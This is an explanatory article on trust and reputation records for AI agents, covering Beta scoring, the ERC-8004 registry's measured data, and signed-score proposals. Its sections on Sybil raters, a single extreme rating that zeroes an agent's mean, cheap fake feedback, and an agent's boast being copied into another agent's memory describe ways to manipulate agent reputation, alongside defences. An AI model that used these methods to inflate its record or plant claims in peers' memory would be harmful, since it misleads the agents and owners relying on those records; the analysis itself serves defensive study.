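# Trust and Reputation Records Among AI Agents

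## What a trust record is and how agents use one

A trust record is the stored history of an agent's dealings with others, together with the ratings and scores based on it. An agent is software that pursues goals with some independence. Today it is usually a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with access to tools and a memory. Agents give each other work, buy each other's services and act on each other's answers, often across companies, and records of past conduct help them choose partners. A group of agents can also use its records to decide who leads, whose vote counts more, and what each member may spend or change.

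The relying agent is the agent that consults a record. The rated agent is the agent whose conduct the record describes, and a rater is any agent, person or program that reports on that conduct.

### The record cycle

Suppose a coordinating agent, A, hires contractor agents for parts of a project. A's record lists 20 jobs by contractor B, 18 good and 2 bad, and only 2 jobs by contractor C, both good.

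The cycle starts when one agent, A, sends another, B, a batch of invoices to total. When B returns the totals, A or a checking program compares them with the request and records the outcome. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that A also issue a signed receipt certifying that B completed a given task on a given date to a given specification. The receipt then goes into a permanent log of B's work.

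Next, A updates B's trust score, a number usually between 0 and 1. The simplest score is the share of B's jobs that were good. The Beta formula, a common refinement, also accounts for the number of jobs. A may then factor in other agents' reports about B. For this purpose, each language-model agent in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a local table of its peers' reputations. It combines its own observations with other agents' reports so that the reports can shift a score without overwhelming first-hand evidence.

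When the next job arrives, A uses the score to decide whether to hire B or C, with or without an extra check, or do the work itself. The score can also set the terms of the job. In the DeepMind framework, agents with little trust work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. *AgentReputation* (2026) requires reputation to govern which agents get work and access and how closely their results are checked, rather than serve only as a passive archive.

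A's decision also affects what evidence it will have next time. If A sends every batch of invoices to B, B's record grows and C's stays at two jobs, however good C is. An agent with a bad score may never get the work that would correct it. Much of what goes into a trust record therefore depends on the choices of the agents who read it.

B and C also show why a single percentage is not enough. C succeeded at 100% of its jobs and B at 90%, but C has done only two jobs and B has done 20. A mediocre contractor that succeeds at 70% of its jobs, each independently of the others, would get its first two right 49% of the time, so C's perfect record is weak evidence that C is any better. The same contractor would succeed at 18 or more jobs out of 20 only about 3.5% of the time. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), which presents an economic model of agent markets, distinguishes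 the level of a reputation, which is how favourable the evaluations are, from its maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. In the model, a rise in either one increases an agent's business or leaves it unchanged. C has the higher level and B the greater maturity, so A has to decide how to weigh one against the other before it can rank them.

### Trust, reputation and credentials

Trust is one agent's own estimate of how another will behave in a given kind of task, while reputation is an estimate pooled from several raters. The two can differ. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The speaker has private knowledge, usually from direct dealings, and relies on it over other people's opinions. Without such dealings, the speaker has to rely on others' reports.

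Trust is also specific to the type of task. B's 18 good invoice jobs are decent evidence that it will handle the next batch well, but poor evidence about whether it can negotiate a contract.

Jøsang distinguishes reliability trust, which is an opinion of how reliable something is, from decision trust, which is the willingness to depend on it. In his example, most people would refuse to climb down from a third-floor window on an old, worn rope during a fire drill. In a real fire, with no other way out, the same people would use the rope, though their opinion of it has not changed. The literature on agents does not always separate the two kinds of trust. For example, Tomašev and colleagues define trust first as a degree of belief and then, a few lines later, as the private threshold that a delegating agent sets. Separating them helps explain why A, with the same estimate of 0.9 for B, would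 hire B to draft a memo, which requires 0.7, but not to make a bank transfer, which requires 0.99.

A credential, by contrast, proves who an agent is, typically by a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the certificates that secure websites authenticate a domain but not the conduct of whoever runs it, and that the newer decentralised identifiers have the same limit. A dishonest agent can still hold a valid key. Jøsang, using terms from a 1996 paper by Rasmussen and Jansson, calls authentication and access control "hard security" and social control through praise and sanction "soft security".

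Soft security still depends on hard security, because without a credential A cannot tell whether the agent now using the name B is the one that did the 20 jobs. The DeepMind receipts combine the two kinds. The signature proves that A issued the statement, but whether the statement is true depends on how well A checked the work.

### Where the idea comes from

The first detailed attempt to give software a working notion of trust was a doctoral thesis by Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*. Marsh distinguished an agent's basic disposition to trust, its general trust in a particular other agent, and its situational trust in that agent for a particular purpose. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, he wrote, but not to fly the plane. Trust values run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1, because he regarded total trust as blind,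 with no weighing of evidence left in it. A stranger may get 0, which keeps "no evidence" apart from "bad evidence". The central formula is a product:

situational trust = utility of the situation × its importance × estimated general trust

With a utility of 0.9, an importance of 0.8 and a general trust of 0.7, the result is about 0.5. The agent cooperates if this exceeds a cooperation threshold, which depends on the situation. It estimates general trust from its memory of similar situations. An optimist takes the highest value it remembers, a pessimist the lowest, and a realist the mean. If A is a pessimist, its trust in B would therefore stay at the lowest value reached after B's failures for as long as A remembered that value, however many good jobs followed.

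Marsh acknowledged the formula's weaknesses, including that two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so an agent facing a harmful situation with a partner it distrusts can compute a positive trust value. The thesis's general method, in which an agent derives a number from past experience and compares it with a threshold to make a choice, has proved more lasting than the formula.

Within a few years, online markets arrived at a similar arrangement for people. After a sale on eBay, buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1, and eBay showed the running total beside each screen name. Resnick and Zeckhauser, who studied the company's data, write that such a system has to let buyers tell trustworthy sellers from untrustworthy ones, encourage sellers to be trustworthy, and discourage untrustworthy sellers from taking part. Only the first of these involves prediction, since the other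 two depend on sellers knowing that future buyers will look at their ratings.

The choice of display also affected the ranking. eBay's running total would put B ahead of C by 16 to 2, but an average, which Amazon used, would put C ahead.

Peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers exchange files directly, had no central company to keep the totals, so their designers looked for ways for the computers to calculate reputations among themselves. EigenTrust is the best-known result. Researchers on open multi-agent systems, where independently built programs come and go, faced much the same problem. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) surveyed a field that had grown considerably by then. Its models included FIRE and TRAVOS, which combine an agent's own experience with reports from others. The growth did not bring much agreement,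 and Jøsang had already complained in 2007 that academics usually designed their systems from scratch and seldom built on one another's.

There were also few real agents to use these models. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, trace three decades of plans for a web of cooperating agents and find that, before language models, such agents stayed largely inside research prototypes and closed systems. Language models removed much of the obstacle because they can interpret ordinary web pages and messages without hand-made annotation. Common protocols followed, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024), which connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (April 2025), which lets agents find and message one another. Both specify how parties communicate but, as Xiong and colleagues note, leave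 the question of whom to trust to application developers. Reputation systems for language-model agents are meant to fill that gap. One example is ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchains that went live in January 2026.

### What changes when the rated party is software

A record is useful only if the thing it describes stays roughly the same. Human sellers sometimes change, as when a shop gets a new owner or a good mechanic retires. The assumption is much less safe for software, which is far easier to change.

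Software can be copied, which can make it unclear which agent a trust record describes. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a proposal for moving agents between models and machines, asks whether two processes that receive the same memory are both the original. It treats migration, restart, replication and descent as different events, with rules about who may authorise a successor. Anyone keeping a trust record needs similar rules. If B moves to a new server, it can fairly keep the record of its 20 jobs. If B's owner starts 50 copies, each may behave like B, at least at first, and the record is then useful evidence about all of them. But the copies will also share B's faults, so if they agree with one another, they should not be counted as 50 independent opinions.

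An agent's model can also change while its name stays the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a company selling access to a model may advertise a large one but serve a smaller one from the same family, a model from another family, or an altered version of the right one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and switches at gateways, services that resell many companies' models through a single address. It distinguishes substitution, where another model answers every request, from dilution, where another model answers only some. B's operator may not know this is happening. If a gateway diverts one request in ten to a weaker model, B's score may fall slightly, and A's record will not show why.

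An agent's instructions matter as much as its model. Its character comes partly from the system prompt, a standing text that its operator places before every conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that had lost this text could resume a conversation in an apparently appropriate way, yet identify themselves as the underlying model or software when asked who was speaking. The study covers one model family and one software setup, so it does not show how common the fault is elsewhere. An agent relying on another may see no sign of the change in an ordinary exchange. A credential would not reveal it either, because the key has not changed.

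Finally, software can produce identities and interactions very quickly. On Ethereum, one of the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, 446 bulk transactions created 15,607 agent identities, nearly half the total, and the largest created 182. Bulk registration shows how little effort a new identity takes, though it is not fraud in itself. Two agents with the same owner could also complete a thousand trivial jobs for each other overnight and rate every one excellent.

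Two old abuses become easier when new names take little money or effort to create. Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party controls and presents as independent. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns of swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents that manipulate markets and evade reputation systems while their owners keep plausible deniability.

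Human markets limit such abuses partly through institutions outside the rating system. A platform can demand a verified bank card or a business licence, and a cheated customer can sue. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that even credit rating agencies could not function without legally defined identities, and that AI agents do not yet have an equivalent registration system. If an agent has no identifiable owner, losing its reputation may be the main penalty for cheating. Gatta and colleagues add that this penalty can be substantial even when a new name costs almost nothing, because a newcomer needs time to win back its customers. How much the penalty deters cheating depends on how quickly a new identity can earn a record like B's.

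## What is recorded and who can write it

So far, A has recorded only that contractor B did 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones, and that contractor C did 2 good jobs. A can use these counts to calculate the percentage of good jobs, but can't tell from them when B's failures happened or how large the failed jobs were. The record also gives other agents no reason to believe A's counts.

### What an entry needs

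A usable entry for one batch of invoices records the parties, the task, the time, the outcome, the value at stake, and proof that the interaction happened.

The parties need identifiers that only they can use, such as public keys, because anyone can copy a display name. The task description must be specific enough for A to ignore invoice work when it hires a negotiator. Recording the time lets A give old jobs less weight. The value at stake matters because twenty good jobs at ten cents each are weak evidence about a job worth $5,000.

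It is more useful to record the outcome as a specific finding, such as "two of 40 totals were wrong", than as a rating, such as "4 out of 5", because other agents can then apply their own standards without guessing what A counts as good. It also helps to record who checked the work and how, since a check by a program that recomputed every total is better evidence than one by an agent that skimmed them.

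The hardest part is proving that the job took place. A's signature is not proof, since A could have invented the job. A payment record shows that money moved between two accounts, but one owner may hold both. If B has to sign an acceptance before A can rate B, A can no longer invent jobs, but B gains some control over who may rate it. Early drafts of ERC-8004, the registry for agents on Ethereum and other blockchains, included a rule requiring this kind of acceptance, which was later dropped.

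### Where to keep the record

Agent A can keep its entries private, rely on the database of a platform where agents trade, accept a score signed by an issuer, or use a public ledger.

| Storage | Who can write | Who can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory | The relying agent, and anyone who can influence its notes | The relying agent | Few entries, and none about strangers |
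| Platform database | The platform and the users it admits | Whoever the platform allows | The operator can change or withhold entries |
| Signed portable score | The issuer | Anyone who receives a copy | The evidence behind the score stays out of sight |
| Public ledger | Anyone the ledger's rules admit | Everyone | Permanent entries can still be false |

A's private memory holds the best evidence for its size, because A saw the jobs itself. A platform records far more jobs, along with payments and disputes, and can refuse ratings from anyone who bought nothing. But its operator may have reasons to favour some sellers, and B usually cannot take its history to a competing platform.

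B can take a signed score with it when it moves, and A can check the signature without contacting the issuer. The score is a summary, though, so A has to trust the issuer's arithmetic and sources. A public ledger shows the individual entries, so A can do its own arithmetic, and no single company can remove entries. But even if nobody controls the ledger, somebody still has to decide what counts as a real entry.

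### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004 has three registries. Each is a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). Each blockchain has its own copy of the registries.

The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a token, which the owner can sell or give away. The token points to a registration file, usually stored outside the contract, which can list the agent's name, description and services. The agent's payment address starts as the owner's address, and changing it requires a signature from the new address.

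The Reputation Registry holds the feedback. To rate B, A submits B's number, a numerical value with its decimal places, and two free-text tags for what the value measures, such as "uptime". The contract always records the parties and the value, and the blockchain supplies the time. A can also add the web address of the service it used, a link to a longer file, and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The longer file has optional fields for the task and proof of payment, but the amount at stake has no standard field of its own.

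Any account may rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators. A rater can revoke its feedback, but the original entry stays visible and is marked as revoked. Anyone can attach a response, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund.

The rules used to be stricter. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required the rated agent to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept a signed authorisation and limited scores to the range from 0 to 100. That draft included a warning that authorisation only partly reduces spam, because Sybil identities can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. For example, an owner can authorise its own second account. The live contract has neither the authorisation nor the limit. Without authorisation, an agent can no longer shut out a client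 who might complain, but strangers can also rate it.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might rerun the job, putting up money it could lose if it lies, or supply a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. Such checks would suit jobs where a client's opinion is not enough evidence. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment of this registry on the main blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026, so feedback was the only reputation evidence available.

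The contract stores no official score for any agent. Its summary function requires the caller to name the raters to include, and returns the mean of their feedback for the tags the caller selects, so two callers who trust different raters can get different scores for B. The designers chose this because they wanted the registry to make feedback public in a common format, and expected other services to work out which raters to believe. The specification warns that an unfiltered mean is vulnerable to Sybil identities.

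Anyone who displays a score therefore has to make up the rules. QuickNode (2026), a company that runs an online explorer for the registry, counts a value towards its feedback score only if it is between 0 and 100 and its tag is on a list of score-like tags. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* also gives each agent a confidence tier: low for fewer than 5 interactions, medium for 5 to 49 and high for 50 or more. B would have medium confidence and C low confidence. QuickNode advises readers to ignore its combined score when confidence is low.

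### What the registry held by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch on each chain to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
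| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records without payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback flagged as Sybil | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

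Most registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but owners had mass-produced many of these files. One description of a trading agent appeared in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on that chain. An owner may have good reason to reserve an identity before using it, but the registry does not distinguish reserved identities from live ones, so the number of registrations is a poor estimate of the number of agents A could hire.

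Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a mean feedback score must meet to be a usable signal. The values must measure the same thing on the same scale. No one should be able to move the score at will with a few hostile entries. Each entry must come from a real interaction that others can verify. And manipulating the score must cost more than it can earn. They conclude that the registry, as deployed, meets none of these conditions.

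#### Mixed scales

SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, which reproduces examples for the standard, shows how the first condition fails. A response time of 560 milliseconds and a revenue of $560 both go into the value field as 560. A learns nothing from their mean, because a lower number is better for response time but worse for revenue.

Selecting a single tag helps only if everyone uses it in the same way. On Ethereum, the 19 values tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, so some raters were evidently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 764 values above 100, of which 730 were revenues. They recommend a public list that sets each tag's unit and range and states whether higher or lower values are better. The contract would reject values outside the range.

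#### One entry against 1,552

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. Its ratings therefore added up to 1,552 × 99.9, or about 155,045. One more rating of −155,045 brings the total to zero, and the mean with it. The contract accepts this value, since it allows anything up to 10³⁸ in either direction. In general, to move the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *τ*, a single rater has to submit

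(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

More honest ratings only make the required number larger. At any volume an agent could reach, it stays far inside the limit.

Restricting values to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this particular attack. A rating of 0 would then lower the same agent's mean only from 99.9 to about 99.8, and an attacker would need 171 such ratings to bring it below 90. At the median cost per record, 171 ratings would cost 46 cents on Base or $9.41 on Ethereum. The mean is much easier to change for agents with few ratings. Counting only values that appear to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed just one more rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90.

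A median resists extreme values better than a mean, because an attacker must submit about as many ratings as all the honest raters combined to set it to any value they choose. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that would cost only about $4 on Base. A better averaging method is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation while entries cost almost nothing to write.

#### Price and reward

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of an attack with the payments that agents received. On Base, the median agent with at least one traceable payment had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of one feedback record. This ratio exaggerates the profit, because an attacker who changes an agent's score does not collect all of the agent's income. The income figure is probably also too low, because it omits payments through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is done. The fourth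 condition still fails after either correction, because a record costs only about a quarter of a cent and an attack is profitable if it wins almost any business.

#### Missing proof

Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback, depending on the chain, had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Some raters might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues searched Base for any payment from each rater in the form that x402 uses. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for web services automatically, usually in a digital dollar. Only 6.2% of the raters had made such a payment to anybody. The others might have paid in another way, paid from another account or used a free service, so their feedback may be real, but A cannot tell it from invented feedback.

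The few records with proof need checking too, because the contract does not verify the proof. Xiong and colleagues suggest confirming that the payment went to the rated agent's registered address before the feedback appeared. But of the 669 records on Base in their data that cite an x402 payment, 668 cite a payment to the same shared escrow contract. The escrow later pays the agent at an address that never matched a registered one in the data. The suggested check would therefore reject all 668, whether or not the work was real, so the escrow would first have to publish which payment belonged to which agent.

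### How far a shared funder proves coordination

The figures for flagged raters depend on one test of who funded their accounts. A blockchain account usually needs some of the chain's own currency to pay fees before it can do anything, and the first transfer is public. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater back to the account that first funded it. If one account funded a second, which funded a third, they grouped all three together. They flagged raters whose funding led back to a common source, even when the raters were on different chains.

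This is good evidence of a connection, but not necessarily of a common owner. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, and two strangers who withdraw from the same exchange may receive them from the same account. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but do not mention excluding exchange accounts. Platforms that set up accounts for their users could have the same effect. Such platforms exist on Base, where an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

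The payment records are another reason for caution. On Base, 770 feedback records included a payment proof, and the test flagged 713 of them. Of the 770, 669 cite a payment that did settle. Even if all 57 unflagged records are among those, at least 612 flagged records cite a real payment. Some owners may have paid themselves, and some raters may have copied the details of other people's payments. But other raters may have been ordinary customers whose accounts a platform had funded, and the test cannot distinguish them from the rest.

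Raters' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination than their funding. In one case on Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. That pattern is hard to explain innocently. The main test can also miss coordinated raters like these, because it ignores contracts and so would not have linked the accounts through their funder.

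On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all the feedback on the chain. These raters were clearly part of an automated operation, though its purpose may not have been to inflate scores. Nearly three quarters of their ratings were exactly 70. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records raised the median agent's score on BNB Smart Chain by 9.1 points. On Ethereum, removing them lowered it by 11 points, which is much more consistent with paid or self-written praise.

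The flagged shares are therefore best read as the extent of possible coordination. Even so, a cautious relying agent that discards every rater with a suspicious funder has no feedback left for 86.8% of the rated agents on Base and has to treat them as strangers.

### Activity that leaves no entry

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined only Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of registered agents had no raters. Most feedback came from ordinary accounts controlled by a private key, and registered agents rarely gave feedback to one another. OB-David takes this as a sign that people do more of the rating than agents. That conclusion is shaky because programs can hold private keys too.

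Readers who replied to the study objected more broadly that agents do most of their work away from the blockchain, so a lack of entries may mean only that nobody recorded the work. OB-David largely agreed, and added that Ethereum's high fees probably discourage feedback. The figures from Xiong and colleagues are consistent with this. About 5% of registered agents had a rating on Ethereum, compared with 56% on Base, where a record costs a twentieth as much. But the feedback on Base was also far more likely to come from flagged raters, so lower fees did not produce a more complete record of honest work.

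This is a good objection to the claim that agents do not trust or work with one another, but it does not help A much. If B has done 500 excellent jobs and none of them appear in the registry, A will find nothing there to base a decision on.

Someone checking one chain can also miss feedback recorded on another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking the registries, counts agents on more than 23 chains and would give each agent one identity and one combined score across all of them. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation (0.05). If both scores measured the agents' quality, they should agree more closely. Xiong and colleagues want better evidence on each chain before scores are combined, because combining them now would mostly let manipulation on the cheapest chain affect an agent's score everywhere.

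### Two proposals for signed scores

Only the issuer can produce a signed score, so the public cannot write one. Two recent proposals show what such a score might contain. Both are individual internet drafts, which anyone can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. The IETF has not adopted either proposal as a standard.

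#### AGTP-TRUST

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes the trust part of AGTP, a proposed protocol for agents. Each agent has an identity document signed by an issuer. The document contains a trust score from 0 to 1 and the time the issuer computed it. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60.

The document also gives the agent a tier for how well its identity is proven. An agent reaches Tier 1 by proving, for example, that it controls an internet domain. Tier 2 rests on an organisation's unproven claim, and Tier 3 is for testing. Hood insists that agents relying on the document keep the tier separate from the score, since an agent with a well-proven identity may still have behaved badly.

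The draft's most useful idea is that a relying agent should accept older scores only for less risky actions and must treat a score without a timestamp as absent. Hood recommends a limit of 24 hours for simple queries, 5 minutes for actions that change something outside the agent, and 30 seconds for purchases. The limit for purchases does not quite fit the draft's recommendation that issuers refresh scores at least every 5 minutes for agents that make transactions. A score refreshed every 5 minutes would be under 30 seconds old only a tenth of the time.

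Hood leaves the scoring formula to the issuer, comparing issuers to credit bureaus, which compete through their own scoring methods. Issuers can publish components of the score, such as behavioural history, but the draft does not require this and does not yet define how to calculate behavioural history. A relying agent can verify that a particular company gave B a 0.78 this morning, but whether that score fairly summarises B's work depends on the company.

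#### SwarmScore

Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, publishes the formula. SwarmScore runs from 0 to 1,000 and covers the last 90 days. Up to 400 points come from browser tasks that a separate protocol has verified, and up to 600 from paid transactions that settled without a refund or dispute:

browser points = success rate × min(1, tasks ÷ 100) × 400

payment points = success rate × min(1, transactions ÷ 50) × 600

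The issuer rounds each part down and adds the results. The second factor in each line keeps an agent with one lucky success from getting a high score. If all of A's jobs were paid transactions, B would have 0.9 × 0.4 × 600 = 216 points and C would have 24.

However, failures do not lower a new agent's SwarmScore until it has more than 50 transactions or 100 browser tasks, because below those limits the number of jobs cancels out of the formula. B's 216 points are 18 successes ÷ 50 × 600, so its two failures have no effect. An agent with 18 successes and 32 failures would get the same score.

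The marketplace holds back part of the buyer's payment until the job is complete, and it holds back less when the agent's score is higher. With a score of 700, an agent on a $1,000 job gets $560 at once and the marketplace holds $440. The share held never falls below a quarter. A false score would therefore put money at risk, and Stone lists several ways to produce one, including many tiny transactions, a choice of only easy tasks, and purchases from accounts that the agent's owner controls. He refers readers to Section 15 for a full treatment of these attacks, but that section contains only one sentence, about registration formalities.

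Publishing the formula lets others check the result. In Stone's sample certificate, an agent has 38 successes in 40 transactions, which gives 456 payment points. The certificate lists 456 in one place and 455 in another, and the signed total uses 455. The draft warns of rounding errors, and this looks like one. An agent relying on a score like Hood's could not detect such an error.

In the March version, Stone signed scores with a shared secret. The same key both made and checked a signature, so any marketplace that could verify a score could also have forged one. The September version uses a key pair, in which the issuer keeps the signing key and publishes the other key for checking.

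### Tampering with stored records

Other agents can influence what a language-model agent stores in its private memory, even without permission to write to it. The memory is often a collection of notes that the model writes after reading other people's text. If agent B sends agent A an invoice report that mentions B's flawless record, A's model may copy the claim into its notes as a fact. A few weeks later, A has no way to distinguish that claim from its own observations.

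Ordinary mistakes can also damage records. Agents often shorten their notes to save space, and "18 of 20 invoice jobs correct" can become "B is reliable", which omits the failures, the number of jobs and the type of task. Someone with access to the storage, such as a careless administrator or an intruder, can also edit an entry directly.

A partial remedy is to keep the trust record separate from the agent's general notes. The program that checks the invoices can write the outcome and its source in fixed fields, and the model can be allowed to read the record but not change it, which keeps B's boast out. This works well for jobs that a program can check. If A's model has to judge the quality of an essay, text from B can still influence the judgment that goes into the record.

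A signature on each entry reveals later changes, as long as an intruder cannot reach the signing key. It does not help if A's model signs B's boast as a fact. Hood acknowledges the same limit for AGTP-TRUST, where an issuer controlled by an attacker can give any score to any agent it is responsible for, and suggests comparing scores from several issuers.

In an append-only log, a writer can add entries but not change old ones, which protects the order and content of the history. A common design puts the hash of each entry into the next one, so that changing entry 5 breaks the link to entry 6. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 5 onwards, so the design reveals such a change only if another party holds a recent hash for comparison. Thousands of computers do this on a public blockchain, but nobody does it for A's private memory unless A regularly sends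 a hash elsewhere.

A blockchain protects only the data stored on it. ERC-8004 stores the link and hash of a longer feedback file on the blockchain, but the file itself may be on an ordinary web server. Anyone can use the hash to check whether the file has been altered, but not to restore it if the owner deletes it. Signed receipts can also be withheld. B can show A the receipts for its 18 good jobs and leave out the two for its bad ones. If the client numbers its receipts to B from 1 to 20, A can see that two are missing. But if the client never wrote receipts for the bad jobs, the numbers run from 1 to 18 and A can't tell that any jobs were left out.

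## Computing a trust score from past outcomes

The simplest trust score is the share of jobs that were good. Contractor B scores 0.90 for 18 good jobs out of 20, and contractor C scores 1.00 for two out of two.

This success rate is unreliable when an agent has done few jobs. A newcomer has no score, since A would have to divide zero by zero. After one job the score can only be 0 or 1, so an agent that fails its first job gets the same score as one that has failed all fifty of its jobs. One more failure would lower C's score from 1.00 to 0.67, but B's only from 0.90 to 0.86.

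### The Beta formula

Jøsang and Ismail proposed the most common remedy in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). Suppose each agent has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of doing a job well. A can't observe *p*, but it can use the record to work out how plausible each value is.

Before any jobs, A treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. For any particular *p*, the chance of seeing *r* good and *s* bad jobs in a given order is *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies the starting plausibility of each *p* by this chance. The starting plausibility is the same everywhere, so the result is simply the curve *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ, rescaled so that the area under it is 1. Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. Its mean is the trust score:

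trust score = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

B scores 19/22, about 0.86, and C scores 3/4, or 0.75. A newcomer scores 1/2. In effect, A adds one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job to every record. This lowers C's score much more than B's, because C has done only two jobs and B has done 20.

In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 0.8, which they mistakenly describe as the most likely value. The most likely value is 7/8, the plain success rate, and 0.8 is the mean. The mean is still the right score to use, since it equals the chance that the next job goes well.

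### How sure the score is

The same curve shows how much A still doesn't know. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is

√(score × (1 − score) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 3))

The standard deviation is about 0.07 for B and 0.19 for C. There is a 95% chance that B's true success rate lies between 0.70 and 0.97. For C the range is 0.29 to 0.99, which rules out very little. Although B has the higher score, there is about a 34% chance that C is the better contractor.

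Without the spread, A cannot tell C from an agent that also scores 0.75 but has 74 good jobs out of 98. One failure would lower C's score to 0.60 and the other agent's only to 0.74.

For a single job with fixed stakes, A can ignore the spread, because its expected profit depends only on the mean. The spread matters when A plans beyond one job. If A signs C up for 100 jobs and C turns out to succeed half the time, about 50 jobs will fail. But a cheap trial job could reveal that C is excellent, while giving B one more job would teach A little.

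A cautious agent can replace the mean with a value that the true success rate probably exceeds. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, do this in a program that decides which of two conflicting claims to keep in a memory that several agents share. It normally uses the plain success rate, but for high-stakes decisions it uses the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval:

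(*q* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *q* is the success rate, *n* is the number of jobs and *z* is 1.96. B gets 0.70 and C gets 0.34. The rule protects A but puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they need nine flawless jobs to match B.

Other designs keep the amount of evidence as a separate number. The agents in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* store both counts and use their total to measure confidence. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, sorts agents into tiers by score and number of interactions.

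### What the formula assumes

Starting every stranger at 0.5 is an assumption about strangers, and it may be a poor one. If most contractors in A's market are good, A can start from the market's average success rate, *a*, and give it the weight of two imaginary jobs:

(*r* + 2*a*) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

With *a* at 0.5 this is the original formula. C moves ahead of B when *a* passes about 0.78. At 0.9, for example, B scores 0.90 and C scores 0.95. B's lead under the original formula therefore depends on a fairly pessimistic view of newcomers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which describes a simulated labour market, sets the starting value to the average of the latest scores that agents in the market have earned on the same task, instead of choosing it by hand.

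The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent. Jøsang and Ismail warn against counting the same feedback twice, but distinct outcomes can also be related. If one faulty exchange-rate table caused both of B's failures, A has learned of only one defect. If A logs a batch of 40 invoices as 40 outcomes, B's record will look much larger than it is.

The formula assumes that *p* stays constant. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old evidence each time new evidence arrives.

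### Partial success and jobs of different sizes

Few jobs are entirely good or entirely bad. Jøsang and Ismail let a rater give a value *v* from −1 to 1 and split it between the two counts:

*r* = *w*(1 + *v*)/2 and *s* = *w*(1 − *v*)/2

The weight *w* is 1 for an ordinary job. If 38 of 40 totals are correct, *v* is 0.9, so A adds 0.95 to B's good count and 0.05 to its bad count.

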